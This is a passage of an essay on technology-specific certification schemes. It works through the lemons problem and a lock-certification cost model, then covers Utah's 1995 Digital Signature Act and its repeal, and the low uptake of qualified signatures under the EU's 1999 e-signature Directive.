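# Technology-Specific Certification: Why Some Schemes Last and Others Wither

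## What certification does and what makes a rule technology-neutral

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) cites two familiar examples, the US Energy Star programme for efficient appliances and the ISO 9001 certificate for a firm's quality management. Governments and industry bodies have also built schemes around a single technology. Utah licensed the bodies that vouched for one kind of digital signature, Malta offered audits of blockchain systems, and several countries put security labels on connected household devices. Some of these schemes became routine, some lapsed, and some spread widely without anyone showing that certified products were better than uncertified ones. Public authorities and companies now face the same design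 choices for AI systems.

### The lemons problem

Certificates exist because buyers often cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. The standard account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses second-hand cars as its example. The seller knows how well the car runs but the buyer does not, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons", in American slang) sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, which in turn lowers the price.

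Akerlof's example shows how far this can go. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 1/2, which buyers value at 3/4, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 3/4, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality drops to 3/8, which buyers value at 9/16. At any price p up to 2, the average quality is p/2 and buyers value it at 3p/4, which is less than p. Above 2 the gap widens, so no car sells at any price.

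Second-hand car markets do exist, and Akerlof says he gave up realism for clarity. This section relies on the weaker conclusion that when buyers cannot see quality, the maker of a good product cannot charge extra for it and has little reason to keep making it.

Several institutions counteract this. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying. Both work only if customers eventually discover the product's quality. With a car, they usually do within months. With software, they may never learn how secure it is, or learn only after a break-in. Cihon and colleagues use "credence attributes" for qualities that outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, and "Potemkin attributes" for those that outsiders cannot detect without inside information. How thoroughly a maker tested its product is a Potemkin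 attribute. Certification is most useful for qualities like these, but the certifier must itself be credible, a point Akerlof makes about schools and their diplomas.

### One lock, from maker to shop

The maker of a door lock that opens by phone might design it to meet a list of requirements, such as no default password, encrypted messages between phone and lock, and five years of security updates. Someone then has to show that the lock meets these requirements, and any procedure for doing so is a *conformity assessment*.

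The cheapest procedure is *self-declaration*, in which the maker checks its own work and signs a statement. Cihon and colleagues call this self-certification and count it as a form of certification, but they note the conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can sometimes address. The conflict is serious enough that self-declaration and certification deserve separate names.

In the more expensive route, staff at an independent laboratory try to break the lock, then write a report. A certification body, which may be the same organisation, reads the report and decides whether to issue a certificate. People usually trust the laboratory because another body has checked and officially confirmed its competence, which is called *accreditation*. Accreditation applies only to the laboratory, and an accredited laboratory can still pass a bad lock.

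Finally the lock reaches a shop, perhaps with a label on the box. A customer who chooses it because of the label is a *relying party*, and so is an insurer that offers a discount to households with a certified lock. A chain of shops that refuses to stock uncertified locks is a *gatekeeper*.

### When a certificate is worth having

A maker applies for a voluntary certificate if the benefit, B, exceeds the cost. B includes any increase in the price the maker can charge, access to customers who would otherwise refuse the product, and any protection the certificate gives in court. The cost includes fees, engineers' time, failed attempts and any redesign.

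That condition is enough to fill a scheme with applicants, but a certificate that everyone obtains does not help a buyer choose. To separate good products from bad, a scheme has to satisfy a stricter condition:

cost for good makers < B < cost for bad makers

The same test can cost two makers different amounts, because the maker of a bad product fails more often. Suppose that half of all lock makers are careful and half careless, and that each sells 10,000 locks during the life of a certificate. The certificate lets a maker charge €20 more per lock, so B is €200,000. Each attempt at the test costs €80,000 in fees and staff time. A careful maker's lock is secure and passes nine times in ten, while a careless maker's lock is insecure and passes three times in ten. A maker that fails may try again at the same odds. On average, the careful maker needs 1/0.9 attempts and pays about €89,000, while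 the careless maker needs 1/0.3 attempts and pays about €267,000. Only careful makers apply, because a careless maker would expect to pay more than B.

The test in this example passes three in ten insecure locks, yet every certified lock is secure because no careless maker finds it worth applying for certification.

If the test is so easy that an insecure lock passes eight times in ten, the careless maker's average cost falls to €100,000, well under B, and it applies too. Every lock on the shelf then ends up with a certificate, so a customer who sees one still knows only that half of all locks are secure. The extra €20 now buys customers nothing, and those who notice will stop paying it.

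If the test were still strict but customers barely cared and would pay only fifty cents more, B would be €5,000. No maker would apply, not even the careful ones, although the test would be just as accurate as before.

A very large B also causes problems. Suppose customers pay €40 more, making B €400,000. Even under the strict test, the careless maker gains by paying €267,000 to keep trying until it passes. If repairing the lock costs €250,000, repairing it first and then passing the test brings the total to about €339,000, so gambling is cheaper. Demand for the certificate has doubled, but the certificate no longer distinguishes careful makers from careless ones. A gatekeeper that requires the certificate can have the same effect, because a maker without one stands to lose all its business with that gatekeeper.

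Cihon and colleagues' remedy, taken from management research, is to make failure expensive. If the laboratory publishes every failure, and each publication costs the maker €100,000 in lost sales, gambling costs €500,000 on average, repairing first costs €350,000, and the careful maker pays €100,000. With B at €400,000, the careless maker repairs its lock. The same research warns that onerous assessments drive away applicants who would pass. Raising the fee carries this risk because careful makers pay it too.

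### Naming the technology or naming the result

Before anyone can test a product, someone must specify which products the scheme covers and what they must do. A *technology-specific* rule names or defines one technical method and attaches duties or benefits to it. A *technology-neutral* rule states a function or result and leaves the method open.

American surveillance law has had both a technology-specific and a technology-neutral version of the same rule, which the law professor Paul Ohm compares in his contribution to Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). The Pen Register Act governs equipment that records whom someone contacts, as opposed to what they say. It once applied only to a device that identified "the numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted on the telephone line" to which it was attached. In 2001 Congress replaced this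 wording with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which covers email and later technologies.

Most rules fall somewhere between technology-specific and technology-neutral. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard illustrate the range with a park that might ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each version covers more than the one before and leaves more room for dispute. A rule's wording doesn't always show how specific it is. The US law against computer hacking defines a computer with a list of device types ("electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical"), which looks specific, but Ohm reports that Congress meant the list to be exhaustive and that a federal appeals court read it to cover mobile phones and iPods.

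Neutrality is also different from vagueness. Crootof and Ard give the examples of a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night, which is neutral but precise, and a duty to use leaf blowers courteously, which is technology-specific but vague.

### The argument over neutrality

Most lawmakers say they prefer technology-neutral rules, usually because they expect them to last longer. Crootof and Ard cite a New York provision that requires every public passenger elevator to have a seat for its operator, which made sense when elevators needed operators. Technology-specific wording can also make legal treatment depend on an incidental engineering detail. Until Congress changed the law in 2007 and 2008, American intelligence agencies faced heavy procedural hurdles if a foreigner's call travelled by fibre-optic cable and almost none if it went by satellite.

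The other main reason for neutrality is that the state should not choose winners. Writing on European telecoms law, Kamecke and Koerber (2008) argue that the market should decide which technologies succeed, and that only an economic analysis of a rule's effects can settle whether the rule is neutral. A rule that reserves a certificate for one method gives that method's vendors an advantage over anyone with a better one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and would mostly avoid new technology statutes. He argues that they entrench incumbents and replace durable general principles with brittle special ones, and that judges applying ordinary law on contracts, harm and crime would do better.

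*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that advocates of technology neutrality use the term in several different senses. A rule may be indifferent to which technology people use, or it may specify a technology and be neutral only about how they implement it. A legislature can truthfully call a rule neutral in the second, narrower sense even if the rule excludes every competing technology.

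A more practical complaint about technology-neutral rules is that they are vague. A firm told to achieve a certain result, rather than to install a certain component, may have to guess which equipment will achieve it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that small companies find this hardest. Some neutral rules therefore list examples of technologies that comply. This helps, though I suspect many firms will treat the examples as requirements.

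Bias is harder to remove when a rule favours a technology without naming it. Legislators write with the technology of their own day in mind, so a law that makes every truck stop to let the driver sleep assumes that the truck has a driver. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, develops the point for American copyright law, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed". Greenberg argues that lawmakers cannot predict what it will cost to apply old rules to an unforeseen technology. The broad wording leaves many cases unclear, and they stay unclear because everyone assumes that a neutral law needs no updating. Judges reach different results depending on which older technology they compare the new one with, and equal treatment on paper tends to favour incumbents whose business the rules already fit. Greenberg would instead list categories of technology and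 have an expert agency keep the list current. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts most of this criticism but doubts that a list would help, because the limits of each category would also be unclear and the law would be tied still more closely to the devices its drafters knew.

Ohm argues for technology-specific rules because they expire when the technology changes, which he calls a "technology sunset", and the government must then return to the legislature for new powers. This is an advantage in surveillance law, where a power over telephones shrinks as people stop using them. The argument applies poorly to certification, because a certified method keeps its legal benefit after a better method appears, until someone repeals the rule.

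The position that seems to me most useful for certification is the trade-off Koops (2006) describes in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* Legislation should abstract from particular technologies as far as it can while still giving people enough legal certainty. How far it can go depends on the rule's purpose and how fast the technology is changing. Koops suggests putting abstract duties in the statute and concrete rules beneath it, with periodic review of the concrete rules. A certification scheme needs something like this in any case, because laboratory staff cannot test a lock for "appropriate security" without a list of specific requirements. European law puts much of that detail in harmonised standards, which experts can revise without amending the statute.

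### Uptake and assurance

*Uptake* is how many eligible products or organisations obtain a certificate, and whether anyone uses it. *Assurance* is how much the certificate raises the probability that a product has the certified property. The lock example shows why one cannot be used to measure the other. When B rose from €200,000 to €400,000, uptake rose from half the makers to all of them, but assurance fell to zero.

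To measure uptake, researchers would first compare the number of certified products with the total number on sale. Five hundred certified locks is a success if 600 locks are on sale, but not if 50,000 are. Researchers would also check whether relying parties act on the certificate, by looking for buyers who pay more for certified products, insurers who ask for certification, and shops that refuse to stock uncertified products.

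Assurance requires evidence about the products themselves. Suppose every lock maker had to take the strict test exactly once. Of 100 locks, half of them secure, 45 secure ones and 15 insecure ones would pass, so a certificate would raise the chance that a lock is secure from 50 to 75 per cent. Estimating such a figure for a real scheme requires retesting certified products independently or comparing their later failures with those of similar uncertified products. The pass rate alone can't provide this estimate, because it can be high either when the laboratory is lax or when most applicants have good products.

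Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, which found that certified firms more often had the relevant practices in place, and that firms with those practices performed better. That correlation is enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but not for a government that wants to know whether the scheme improved firms' conduct, because the better firms may have been the ones that applied.

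Certificates can mislead even when the laboratory makes no mistakes. Cihon and colleagues distinguish "symbol-substance decoupling", where certified products do not meet the criteria, from "means-ends decoupling", where they meet the criteria but the criteria do not serve their purpose. Retesting against the same criteria will expose only symbol-substance decoupling. For example, a lock may have no default password, encrypt every message and receive its updates on time, but still open when a magnet is held against the casing, and someone has to count break-ins to discover this.

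## Writing one technology into law: Utah's licensed digital signatures

Utah's Digital Signature Act, which became law on 9 March 1995, took the technology-specific approach about as far as it can go. It gave legal privileges to one cryptographic method and had the state license the businesses that would make the method usable between strangers. Very few people seem to have signed anything this way, and the legislature repealed the Act in 2006. Websites everywhere rely on the same cryptography, so the method itself did not fail.

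### How a digital signature works

Suppose a furniture maker in Provo emails a timber dealer in Ogden, whom she has never met, to order $30,000 of oak. Before he ships anything, the dealer wants to know that the order came from her, that nobody altered it on the way, and that she can't disown it later.

Her software generates two linked numbers, a *private key* that she keeps secret and a *public key* that she gives to anyone who asks. To sign the order, the software runs it through a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length called the digest. Changing one word of the order changes the digest, and nobody can work backwards from the digest to the text. The software then combines the digest with her private key to produce the signature, which she sends with the order. The dealer's software calculates the digest of the order it received, applies her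 public key to the signature, and checks that the two results match.

A toy version of RSA, the leading method when Utah legislated, starts by multiplying 3 by 11 to get 33. Her public key is the pair 33 and 3, and her private key is 7. If the digest is 4, she calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as her signature. The dealer calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If someone had changed the quantity of oak and the digest had become 5, the check would have failed. The keys undo each other because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to split.

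This shows only that the signer held a certain private key. An impostor could generate a pair of keys and publish the public one under the furniture maker's name. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996), a law student's long critique of the Utah Act, explains the usual remedy. The furniture maker takes her public key to a certification authority and shows identification. The authority issues a certificate, a short electronic document that states her name and public key and carries the authority's own digital signature. The dealer checks that signature too, using the authority's public key, which a higher authority vouches for. If a thief copies her private key, she reports the theft and the authority puts her certificate on a revocation list, which the dealer should check before he loads the lorry. Keys, certificates, authorities and lists together make up a public-key infrastructure, or PKI.

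### What the Act built on the method

Utah put a state agency, the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, at the top of this hierarchy and had it license the authorities below. An authority's certificate confirmed only the name attached to a key, so the licence, by which the state vouched for the authority itself, worked as the certification scheme.

To get a licence, an authority needed competent staff, computer systems reasonably secure from intrusion, and a "suitable guaranty", a bond or letter of credit that people could collect from if they won a court judgment against the authority. The 1995 text reserved licences for lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and some public bodies, but the legislature dropped that restriction a year later. An accountant or security specialist had to audit each licensed authority annually and grade it on a four-step scale from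 full compliance to noncompliance, and the state published the grade. Licensed authorities ran the *repositories*, online databases where anyone could look up certificates and revocations.

Licensing was voluntary, but the Act encouraged it with legal advantages. A digital signature backed by a licensed authority's certificate satisfied any legal requirement for a signature, and the signed document counted as a written one. In a dispute, a court had to presume that the signature belonged to the person named in the certificate and that this person had meant to sign. A licensed authority that had followed the rules was not liable for a forged signature. If it had certified a false fact, its liability was capped at the "recommended reliance limit", a sum stated in the certificate, and excluded lost profits.

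According to Biddle's summary, supporters of the law argued that nobody on the Internet could be sure who had sent a message, that certification authorities could solve this problem, and that the authorities would not go into business while their liability was uncertain and possibly immense. The drafters wanted to remove that legal obstacle first. George Danielson, Utah's digital signature coordinator, told Government Technology that the private sector would build the system under light regulation. He expected big national banks to handle high-risk keys for high fees and local businesses like "Nick and Tony's Body Shop" to issue minor ones.

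### From the first licence to repeal

The first authority to hold an active licence was Digital Signature Trust, a subsidiary of Zions First National Bank. Its licence took effect on 19 November 1997, thirty-two months after the Act became law, and *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust* (Jueneman, 1997) called it the first in the world. CertCo, a New York company, supplied the technology for the top of the hierarchy under a deal worth close to $50,000, according to Nextgov's *CertCo Leverages Utah Digital Signature Deal* (1997). Alan Asay, the Act's principal drafter, who by then worked for CertCo, told American Banker that a digital signature was now "as good as a paper signature in the state of Utah".

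There appears to be no published total of the authorities Utah licensed or the certificates people used, so the evidence on uptake is fragmentary. *Banks being allowed to use digital signatures* (The Daily Universe, January 1998) reported that digital signatures had replaced some faxes and that electronic court filing would come next. In May 2002 a state office that funds businesses opened a website where applicants could sign agreements using digital certificates. *Utah Uses Digital Signatures To Secure Deals* (Bhambhani, 2002) reported that one rural business had used it and four more would sign that week. This was only one office's new service, but it was still news seven years after the Act. When a state senator proposed repeal in late 2005, Phil Windley, formerly Utah's chief information officer, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* that he had no objection, since the law was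 "not being used".

The legislature had already begun to retreat in 2000. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) changed one word in the division's duties, so that it "may" rather than "shall" be a certification authority. The same bill removed an exemption from the yearly audit for very small issuers, such as one that had issued fewer than six certificates in the past year with reliance limits totalling no more than $10,000. A small business that wanted a licence would now have to pay for an audit every year.

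In the same session Utah adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a technology-neutral model law written for all the states. That summer President Clinton signed the federal E-Sign Act, which borrowed much of its language from the uniform act (Udell, 2000, *Digital Signature Laws*). He signed it electronically as a symbolic gesture, using technology from Digital Signature Trust, before signing it in ink.

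In 2006, Senator Lyle Hillyard, who had sponsored the neutral uniform act in Utah, introduced *S.B. 20* to repeal the Digital Signature Act. The bill deleted the Act and changed references in other statutes to the uniform act. According to the National Notary Association, the Digital Signature Act failed because its commitment to a single technology no longer fit with the neutral laws and because PKI had not been widely adopted in the state.

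### One order of oak under two laws

American contract law generally requires a signed writing for a sale of goods worth $30,000, so the furniture maker has to sign her order. Under the Utah Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), she can sign it by typing her name at the bottom of the email. An electronic signature is any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to or associates with a record, intending to sign it. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that they did. An emailed order followed by an emailed acceptance would probably be enough.

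To use the Digital Signature Act, the signer needed a key pair, a valid certificate from a licensed authority and signing software. The dealer needed software to check her signature, and he lost the Act's protection if he knew that she did not rightfully hold the key or had broken her duties as its holder.

A typed name could still count as a signature in 1996, because the Digital Signature Act left other law on signatures in place. The two laws differ mainly in what happens when the furniture maker says she never placed the order. Under the neutral law, the dealer has to show that the signature was her act, which he may do "in any manner". He might produce earlier emails, the delivery address, a record of a phone call or a digital signature. Under the Digital Signature Act, a court presumed that the signature was hers, and she had to prove otherwise.

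### Who pays when a key is stolen

That presumption was one of Biddle's main objections. The drafters' commentary described it as merely deciding who must bring evidence first, but Biddle thought the burden might be heavier in practice. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* explains why. The Act gave a digitally signed document the weight of a notarised one, so the supposed signer needed "clear and convincing evidence" to rebut the presumption, whereas someone facing a forged paper signature could overcome the presumption of validity just by denying the signature.

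The Act also put most of the loss on the user. Suppose a thief copies the furniture maker's private key and orders the oak for delivery to a rented yard. The authority owes nothing if it followed the rules, and the furniture maker is liable without limit if she was careless with her key. If the thief had stolen her credit card number instead, she would usually have lost no more than $50. FindLaw quotes one commentator's summary of the user's position: "Grandma chooses a poor password and loses her house." The dealer can lose money too. If the authority carelessly gave the thief a certificate in the furniture maker's name with a reliance limit of $10,000, the dealer can recover at most $10,000 of his $30,000 from the authority.

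Users also could not easily tell what care the law expected of them. When a reader of an online mailing list asked whether "reasonable care" of a key included keeping one's computer free of viruses, Biddle (1996), in *Digital Signature Legislation*, answered that the Act did not settle the question and that courts would have to decide it case by case. The statute did, however, spell out the duties of certification authorities.

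Biddle (1997), in *Legislating Market Winners*, argued that no liability rule could make the certification authority business model work. Someone has to bear the loss from a stolen key. If the key's owner bears it, ordinary people face ruin. If the certification authority bears it, the authority becomes an insurer of every transaction and has to charge accordingly. If the recipient bears it, checking the certificate brings little benefit. Biddle concluded that the market would have dropped this model in favour of others that avoided the problem. Legislators who rewrote liability law to preserve it were protecting a design nobody had shown to be wanted. Biddle thought such bills kept appearing partly because the same infrastructure suited supporters of key escrow, under which a third party keeps copies of people's encryption keys. Biddle proposed removing specific legal barriers to electronic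 commerce and otherwise leaving the market alone.

In *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, Melling defended a similar Washington State law against this criticism. Melling argued that if a statute supplies only default rules, the legislature has not picked a winner, because companies that dislike the rules can write their own contracts. Melling did agree that consumers needed better protection against fraudulent signatures. The argument works less well for Utah, where some rules were not defaults. Users had to compensate the authority for losses caused by their false statements, and the Act forbade contracts that limited this duty. Utah also designed its system for strangers, like the furniture maker and the dealer, who have no earlier contract in which to change the defaults.

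### How companies dealt with strangers

Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, doubted that strangers wanted to make contracts this way. By early 2001, six years after Utah legislated, Internet contracts that relied on digital signature certificates were "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". Winn cites a trade report that since 1998 VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers but only about 345 for clients. Nearly all the demand was for certificates that identified machines, without anyone consciously signing anything.

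Companies that do regular business with each other can confirm each other's identity by phone, fax or a meeting and then agree on rules for their online dealings. Winn calls these arrangements "closed" systems and expected digital signatures to do better in them than among strangers. The electricity industry already had one, set up by federal regulators, in which companies had used certificates since 1996 to identify themselves when reserving capacity on power lines. Winn worried that laws written for dealings between strangers could interfere with closed systems, whose members want to set their own liability rules.

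Online shoppers and shops were usually strangers, but shoppers could pay by credit card. Udell (2002) observed in *Utah's PKI experiment* that the $50 cap on cardholders' liability supported all of e-commerce, and that the industry wrote off fraud as a cost of doing business. A shop that expects the card payment to go through has little reason to ask who the customer is, and no reason to make her register with a certification authority first.

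The neutral laws accept very weak evidence, as defenders of digital signatures could fairly object. An executive at Digital Signature Trust told BizWest (2000) that under E-Sign an electronic signature "can be pressing the number nine on my phone", and argued that his company's customers were buying protection from fraud beyond the legal minimum. The neutral act leaves that protection in place. It lets a party prove who signed by showing how well the security procedure works, and a digital signature is much better evidence than a keypress. Udell was at first dismayed that E-Sign gave no guidance on keys or authorities, but still thought that citizens with digital IDs would be able to sign documents and encrypt messages.

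The defenders also argued that Utah's Act provided legal certainty. The neutral laws provided some too, by establishing that a contract is not invalid merely because it is electronic, but they offered less certainty about who had signed it. Utah's Act offered more on that point, but largely by disadvantaging anyone whose key was stolen.

### Why hardly anyone used it

Utah's Act depended on a specific use of public-key cryptography, in which a hierarchy of authorities would certify the identities of individual people so that they could sign contracts. The cryptography itself remained in use after the statute ended, so the usual criticism of technology-specific laws, that the technology goes out of date, does not explain the Act's failure.

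Pre-emption by neutral law explains the repeal better than it explains the lack of use. The law-journal article *Washington's Electronic Signature Act* points out that E-Sign overrides state laws that favour certain technologies. The Utah Act's special privileges were therefore legally vulnerable after 2000. But most of the period in which VeriSign found so few clients came before E-Sign. Digital Signature Trust had also held its licence for about two and a half years before Utah's neutral act took effect, with no visible surge in signing.

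The Act's drafters had blamed the authorities' fear of liability. But Utah capped that liability in 1995 and still waited almost three years for its first active licence, so fear of lawsuits can't have been the only thing keeping authorities away. The users' unlimited liability may have put some people off, but Winn's near-zero figure covered Internet commerce in general, much of it outside the reach of any Utah-style law. The same figure counts against the harsher claim in Financial Cryptography (2006) that Utah-style laws were one reason digital signatures were rare. The Utah model may have influenced what vendors built, but it can hardly explain why buyers who had never heard of it were indifferent.

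J. Scott Lowry, the president of Digital Signature Trust, had another explanation. Government Technology reported that he told Congress differing state laws would confuse the market and slow adoption. E-Sign reduced that confusion in 2000, but the technology still did not catch on in Utah.

The furniture maker had to obtain a certificate, typically valid for one year, buy software and accept open-ended liability, while most of the benefit went to the dealer, who got better proof of who had placed the order. She would have gone to this trouble only if he refused unsigned orders or offered her a better price, and dealers did neither. Without customers for certificates, an authority had little reason to pay for a bond, a yearly audit and a licence. Lack of demand therefore seems the best explanation for the scheme's failure, with cost and liability reducing demand further and the neutral laws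 removing the last legal reason to get a certificate. People did use certificates where a single body controlled access to something valuable, such as capacity on power lines.

Other states copied Utah before any of this was known. The American Bar Association's information security committee had planned a model act for June 1995 but put it off indefinitely, and one member told Biddle that most of the committee thought laws like Utah's "simply unnecessary". State legislators used Utah's Act as their model instead, and by April 1996 five states were considering or had enacted bills based directly on it. Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* named Chile and Germany among the governments that were using or had used the Act as a blueprint. Several of the American bills soon failed or departed from Utah's model, including Georgia's, which died in committee, and Arizona's,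 which was amended.

Washington enacted its version in 1996, with a signature test almost identical to Utah's, and kept it thirteen years longer than Utah did. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1908* (2019) recorded that the state had no licensed certification authorities or recognised repositories on 1 January 2019. The House voted 97 to 0 for repeal and the Senate 47 to 0. Washington had never adopted the uniform act, so that law can't explain the lack of licensed authorities, although E-Sign applied there as everywhere else.

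Nebraska still approves certification authorities under its own digital signature law. The Nebraska Secretary of State's *Approved List of Certification Authorities* (2025) contains three companies, DigiCert, DocuSign and GlobalSign, all approved since June 2024. An authority can qualify through accreditation, licensing or approval it already holds, which presumably keeps the cost of joining low for large companies with customers elsewhere. The list does not show how many Nebraskans use these companies' certificates to sign documents.

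## A certified tier inside a neutral law: electronic signatures in Europe

European law on electronic signatures dates from December 1999, when the European Union adopted *Directive 1999/93/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1999). It combined two approaches that Utah put into separate statutes. The Directive gave every electronic signature some legal protection, including those made by cheaper methods, but only a signature that met strict technical conditions counted as a handwritten one. One condition was that an independent body had approved the device that made the signature.

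### The three tiers

A *simple* signature is any electronic data attached to other data to authenticate it. Typing a name under an email or using a PIN is enough, according to the European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006). An *advanced* signature must identify the signer, belong to that signer alone, reveal any later change to the text, and be created by means that the signer "can maintain under his sole control".

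A *qualified* signature is an advanced signature that has a qualified certificate and is made with a "secure-signature-creation device". The certificate comes from a provider that checks identities, runs a revocation service, employs expert staff and has enough money or insurance to pay damages. The device must keep the signing key secret and protect it against use by others.

| Tier | What it requires | Legal effect |
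|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any electronic data that authenticates other data | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or lacks the features of the qualified tier |
| Advanced | Identifies the signer, belongs to the signer alone, stays under the signer's control, exposes later changes | The same protection, though it will usually be better evidence |
| Qualified | An advanced signature, a qualified certificate and an approved device | Satisfies a legal requirement for a signature as a handwritten one does on paper |

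A qualified certificate, like those in Utah, certifies a person's key, not a product. Product certification applied to the signing device. Each member state could designate bodies to decide whether a device met the requirements, and every other member state had to accept their decisions. By contrast, the Directive barred governments from requiring providers to get permission before opening for business. It required only "appropriate" supervision of those that issued qualified certificates to the public.

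The qualified tier's value to a signer depended on national law. In much of Europe a sale of goods needs no signature, so a handwritten one adds only evidence, but a fixed-term employment contract in Germany does need one. The Directive left such rules to each country, including rules that require paper. The full legal benefit therefore applied only to transactions for which a country required a signature and allowed an electronic document. For everything else, the signer was paying for stronger proof in a possible dispute, and in 2006 the Commission found no representative case law on how courts treated that proof.

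Providers of qualified certificates carried more risk than Utah's licensed authorities. A provider was liable to anyone who reasonably relied on false information in a certificate, unless it could prove it had not been negligent, although it could limit the value of the transactions the certificate covered. The Directive had no comparable rule for cases where a thief signed with someone else's genuine key. Lundqvist (2017) argues in *E-Signature Law and Consumer Protection Within the European Union* that European law gives consumers limited protection when someone forges their electronic signatures.

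### How neutral wording led to smart cards

The Directive's preamble calls for an approach "open to various technologies and services", and the simple tier fits that description. The upper tiers are neutral only in Reed's narrower sense of neutrality between implementations of one technology.

The definition of an advanced signature names no technology, but in 1999 the established way to identify a signer and show any change to the text was a digital signature of the kind Utah had written into law. The Commission conceded in its review that the definition "refers mainly" to signatures based on public-key infrastructure, but still described the Directive as technology-neutral. The requirements for a qualified certificate narrowed the choice further because the certificate had to contain the data for checking the signature and carry the provider's own advanced signature.

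Other clauses limited where the private key could be kept. The signer had to keep control of it, and a provider that managed keys for its customers could not store or copy them, so the customer had to hold the key. Viruses can read files on an ordinary home computer, so a key stored there was hard to describe as secret. The *Final Report* of EESSI, the European standards initiative set up to fill in the technical detail, called for security requirements for "trustworthy hardware devices". It recommended accepting tests under a US government standard for cryptographic modules or under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products.

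In July 2003 the Commission published references to the resulting standards. National authorities had to presume that a product built to those standards complied with the law. A manufacturer with a different design could still apply to an approval body, but its product did not get that presumption. By 2006 the usual device was a smart card, a plastic card with a chip that holds the key and does the signing calculation. The customer also needed a card reader and software.

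### The 2006 review

The Commission had to report on the Directive by July 2003 but did not do so until March 2006, drawing on a consultants' study from 2003 and informal consultations. It found that people used qualified signatures "much less than expected". Users had no single certificate for signing documents and transactions generally, as they could with a pen. One of the Directive's main aims was for qualified signatures to circulate freely between member states, but the Commission could not properly assess whether they did because so few existed.

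Simpler methods were growing. The two main applications were online public services and personal online banking, and most banks relied on one-time passwords. The customer types in a short code from a small token or printed list, and each code works only once. The Commission classed this as the simplest form of electronic signature. That classification is broad, because the same review says authentication counts as a signature only when it relates to particular data, and many banks used the codes just to let customers log in. Some of the growth in "simple signatures" was therefore growth in logins, though the review also noted that customers were increasingly signing individual transactions.

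The review lists many obstacles to qualified signatures. Public-key systems were complex, and cards and readers were expensive. Certificates often worked with only one application, creating what the Commission called "isolated" islands. Companies that had to keep signed documents for thirty years or more were unsure how anyone would verify the signatures by then. But the Commission concluded that the main obstacle was economic. Service providers had little incentive to develop a signature that worked everywhere and preferred solutions for their own services. They were also reluctant to let customers use their login devices elsewhere, mainly because of liability.

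The Commission published no costs or counts of signatures to support this ranking, so it is only an informed judgement. The review does note that banks commonly gave smart cards to corporate customers, for whom higher security was worth the expense. This favours the ranking, because the banks could evidently make the technology work but chose not to buy it for ordinary households.

The Commission still concluded that the Directive had largely met its objectives and that there was no clear need to revise it. That conclusion was defensible for legal recognition, which all 25 member states had by then written into national law. The Commission also wrote that legislation cannot create demand for public-key infrastructure, something Utah's legislators had tried to do.

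### Why signature cards did not spread

Researchers who study how innovations spread ask whether a new product is better than what people already have, fits their habits, is easy to use, can be tried cheaply, and has visible benefits. The signature card did badly on all five. A pen costs almost nothing, but to try the card, a customer first had to prove her identity to a provider, buy a reader and install software. The main benefit, stronger proof, would appear only if someone later disputed the signature.

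Like a telephone, the card was also of little use until enough others had joined the network. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers who each sign one contract a year. Accepting electronic signatures costs it €50,000 a year and saves €5 in paper and postage on each contract, so it breaks even when 10,000 customers, or 10 per cent, have cards. If only 2 per cent have them, it saves €10,000 and makes a net loss of €40,000. A customer meanwhile pays €20 a year for the card, reader and certificate, and saves €2 of time and trouble with each electronic signature. She needs to use it ten times a year to break even, but the insurer gives her only one occasion. Customers and companies therefore wait for each other, even though both would gain if enough on each side moved together.

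A bank that issues tokens for one-time passwords avoids this deadlock, because all its customers have the token as soon as the bank sends it. But the bank has no strong reason to let other companies rely on its tokens. If a thief used a customer's token to take out a €20,000 loan from another company, that company might blame the bank, which would have earned little or nothing from the transaction.

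Germany tried to make qualified signatures easier for customers to obtain. Geis and Klas (2005), in *Die Novelle des Signaturgesetzes*, reported that the signatures had not been a success with the public and had disappointed providers. An amendment that took effect in January 2005 simplified the identity check and let providers complete electronically some steps that had required paper. Muntermann, Roßnagel and Wilke (2009), in *Strategien im Internet*, found that signatures had still hardly caught on among German bank customers. Someone who chose a financial product online had to switch to paper to sign for it, which undermined the service and the marketing campaigns that had attracted the customer. They put their hopes in the coming electronic identity card, which could carry a qualified signature, and argued that enough people would then have a suitable card to reach the critical mass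 that the market had failed to produce.

### What the 2014 Regulation changed

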